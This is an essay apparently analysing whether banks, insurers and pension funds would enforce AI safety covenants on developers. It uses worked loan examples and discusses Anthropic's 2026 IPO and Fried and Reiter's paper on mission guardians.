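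The bank would break even only if enforcement cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, 20 times the 0.1-point cut in this example. A cut of 0.018 points would benefit society enough to offset the bank's loss. A real bank would also be far more confident about the cost than the benefit, because its analysts can estimate from the borrower's accounts how lost sales would affect repayment, but nobody can measure a 0.1-point change in the risk of catastrophe.

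A lender can lose no more than it lent, however bad the disaster. Mowshowitz considers the extreme case in comparing Anthropic's debt with its shares. He writes that the company might do well or might kill everyone, and that the two investments would perform identically if it killed everyone. The price of the debt therefore provides almost no information about the worst risk.

### When creditors prefer caution

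There is a good argument that lenders should still care more about safety than shareholders do, because lenders gain so little when a gamble succeeds. Suppose the smaller Fernhill, worth $700 million and owing $500 million, could release a model early. The release has an 80% chance of raising the company's value to $1.2 billion and a 20% chance of causing an accident that cuts it to $300 million.

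| | Wait | Release early, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $500 million | $460 million |
| Shareholders | $200 million | $560 million |

The bank would rather wait than take the gamble that the shareholders prefer. This is consistent with evidence that companies lowered their operating risk after creditors helped bring new directors onto their boards.

If Fernhill were already in trouble, the bank too would prefer an early release instead of waiting. If the company were worth only $300 million, waiting would leave the bank with $300 million. An early release with an 80% chance of raising the company's value to $800 million and a 20% chance of cutting it to $100 million would give the bank $420 million on average.

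Anthropic's banks resemble the cautious lender, since the company is worth far more than it owes. Its chip lenders' interests are more mixed because some of the rent they expect depends on revenue Anthropic doesn't earn yet. They might dislike a six-month pause as much as a scandal that drove customers away.

Lenders with money in several developers have another reason to enforce a safety default. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Apollo's funds, for example, help finance chips for both Anthropic and SpaceX. If the bank in the invented example had lent $9 billion to each of three developers and a catastrophe at one would ruin all three, its gain from enforcing would rise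 from $9 million to $27 million, still much less than $180 million.

### What could change the decision

The same invented loan shows how much different reforms would help. In each case the bank compares its average gain from enforcing with its average cost:

| Change | Gain to the lender | Cost to the lender | Would it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | $180 million | No |
| The law makes the bank pay for up to $50 billion of the harm | $59 million | $180 million | No |
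| Enforcement also cuts the chance of a smaller accident that would bankrupt Fernhill by 5 points | $234 million | $180 million | Yes |
| A foundation pays the bank $175 million if it enforces | $184 million | $180 million | Yes |
| A public lender counts the whole cost to society | $1 billion | $180 million | Yes |
| The bank orders only an outside review | $4.5 million | $2.25 million | Yes |

Making lenders liable works poorly for the largest disasters. The bank in the example wouldn't enforce unless it faced $171 billion of liability, and few banks would lend to an AI developer on those terms. Making the developer liable gives the bank no more reason to enforce when a catastrophe would already wipe out its loan. It can make a large difference in smaller accidents, because an expensive lawsuit could bankrupt a developer that would otherwise have survived.

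Developers already face some legal risk of this kind. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it concealed risks and used inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes. If courts award large damages, lenders will have more reason to read safety reports.

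In this example, a foundation could pay $175 million for a $1 billion reduction in expected harm. The payment would give the bank a reason to find fault with the borrower, so it should depend on a finding by the Safety Examiner. The foundation could instead provide a small part of the loan, in return for the right to block any waiver of a safety default. The other lenders would want a higher interest rate, because they would bear most of the cost of the foundation's decisions.

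A public lender could in principle take harm to everyone into account, but governments also want fast growth and military advantage, and an official may not want to be blamed for bankrupting a national champion. The US Treasury seldom used its right to appoint directors at banks that had missed dividends.

The outside review is the most practical of these options. Under the table's assumptions, it raises the chance of non-payment by only 0.05 points and gives half of the safety benefit, so the bank would order it without any subsidy or new law. The agreement could make the review more certain by having it start whenever the Examiner found a safety default, without a decision by the bank. Fernhill and the bank could still delete that term together later, unless the agreement gave a third party, such as a foundation, a veto over the deletion.

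### Insurance and other market proposals

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that governments should make more use of insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence alongside regulation. They describe how an investor values a risky project with a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × variability of the return)

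Suppose a lender expects to earn $400 million from a loan, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, and its risk aversion is 0.2. The loan is worth $200 million to it, which is the expected return minus 0.2 times the standard deviation. If an audit then reveals that accidents are more likely than the lender thought, and the standard deviation rises to $1.5 billion, the value falls to $100 million. The lender would charge more or ask for better safeguards. Tomei and colleagues add that during periods of hype, investors tend to underestimate both the risk and their own aversion to it.

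The formula has the same gap as the bank's calculation. Tomei and colleagues point out that the expected return leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately includes it. They hope that standard disclosures and insurance will turn more of that harm into a cost for investors, but they don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

Insurance has changed behavior elsewhere. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners replaced their roofs to get better rates. A loan agreement could require Fernhill to insure against accidents, and make it a default if the insurer cancelled the policy. A lender could verify the cancellation as easily as a ship's loss of class. If the insurer would have to pay out $20 billion after a catastrophe, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would also save it $20 million on average, more than twice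 what the bank would gain. The policy should pay victims and not the bank, because a bank insured against its own losses would care less about accidents. Broadcom's guarantee already gives the lenders it protects less reason to care about them.

But AI accidents are hard to insure because insurers can't easily see why a model behaves as it does, and because a flaw in one widely used model could cause claims from thousands of companies at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers might eventually pass the largest risks on through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined disaster happens. Those bonds would need a trigger as precise as a safety default's, and a badly chosen one could leave an insurer with a huge loss and no payment from the bond.

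### Ways around a safety covenant

Fernhill could escape the safety covenant by borrowing $9 billion from a lender that didn't require one and repaying the first bank, since the covenant would end with the loan. Competition among lenders has already helped Anthropic borrow from those who accepted less financial information than others wanted, and it would probably eliminate an unusual safety clause too. A shared standard would help, as the Equator Principles did for project loans, but lenders that agree on terms together need advice on antitrust law.

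A developer that stayed with its bank could still hide an incident, but graded remedies make this less tempting. Under the schedule, Fernhill would pay for an outside review if it reported a break-in on time, but might have to accept a new director if the Examiner discovered that it had lied. The harsher remedy discourages lying only if someone has a reasonable chance of catching the lie.

Investors may also use their power to make a company less careful. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that venture capitalists could use staged payments to press a start-up to make safety a lower priority. SoftBank's staged payments to OpenAI show how strong this kind of pressure can be, although SoftBank used them to demand a new corporate structure.

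### Ben & Jerry's risk

If financiers won't enforce safety terms, a company could give that power to people who don't care about profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard examine the dangers of doing so. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only three companies with investors that have let such guardians override the investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

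Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them and they have no incentives tied to good results. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely. The directors had hurt the investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call the risk of such an outcome "Ben & Jerry's risk".

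They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. He soon returned, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Anthropic has avoided such a crisis so far, perhaps because a large enough majority of its stockholders can remove the trust's power. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". It protects investors but makes the trustees less able to protect anyone else.

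Two failures are not much evidence, and an ice cream licence is very different from AI safety. OpenAI's directors may also have failed because they prepared badly for how staff and investors would react. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the paper is a useful warning about the Safety Examiner, who would not answer to investors either. The schedule limits that danger by confining the Examiner to narrow questions of fact and leaving the harshest remedies to the lender.

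Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do society much good, because competitors without guardians would rush to take up any profitable work those companies refused. A safety covenant that applied to only one developer would have the same weakness.

### What investors have asked for

In May 2026 the comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of the Californian pension fund CalPERS wrote to SpaceX, objecting to how much power it reportedly planned to give its management (NYC Comptroller, 2026). Their funds together held more than $1 trillion. SpaceX listed the following month, and Elon Musk kept most of the votes.

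In an October letter to Dario Amodei, Levine urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* quotes him as writing that the company "should focus its energies on addressing these unprecedented risks". He also cited Amodei's own call for a slower pace, arguing that the timing of a share sale required the same prudence.

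The city's pension funds had little bargaining power. Only about $7 million of their roughly $330 billion was invested in Anthropic. Levine's office told reporters that because the funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, they would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined it. They therefore couldn't credibly threaten not to buy the shares.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the letter. It published its prospectus 11 days later and began trading on 19 November. It sold the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had offered, so the safety concerns did not leave it short of buyers.

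Other advice to investors has been less demanding. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* recommends looking for information about safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and watching whether stronger safeguards could slow new products or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur whom Observer interviewed, thinks Anthropic must persuade investors that safety helps it compete and need not hold back its growth. Investors who think this way would welcome a safety report but might sell their shares if it led to a pause.

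Large pension funds have more reason than most investors to want strict terms, because they own shares in thousands of companies that an AI catastrophe could damage. If a catastrophe cut the value of the New York City funds by 10%, a 0.1-percentage-point fall in its probability would be worth $33 million to them, compared with $9 million for the invented bank. Pension funds that buy shares through an index have no contract to negotiate, but they also invest in private credit funds like those that Apollo and Blackstone manage, where they can negotiate terms. A pension fund could make its next investment conditional on the credit fund including a safety covenant in any new loan to an AI developer.
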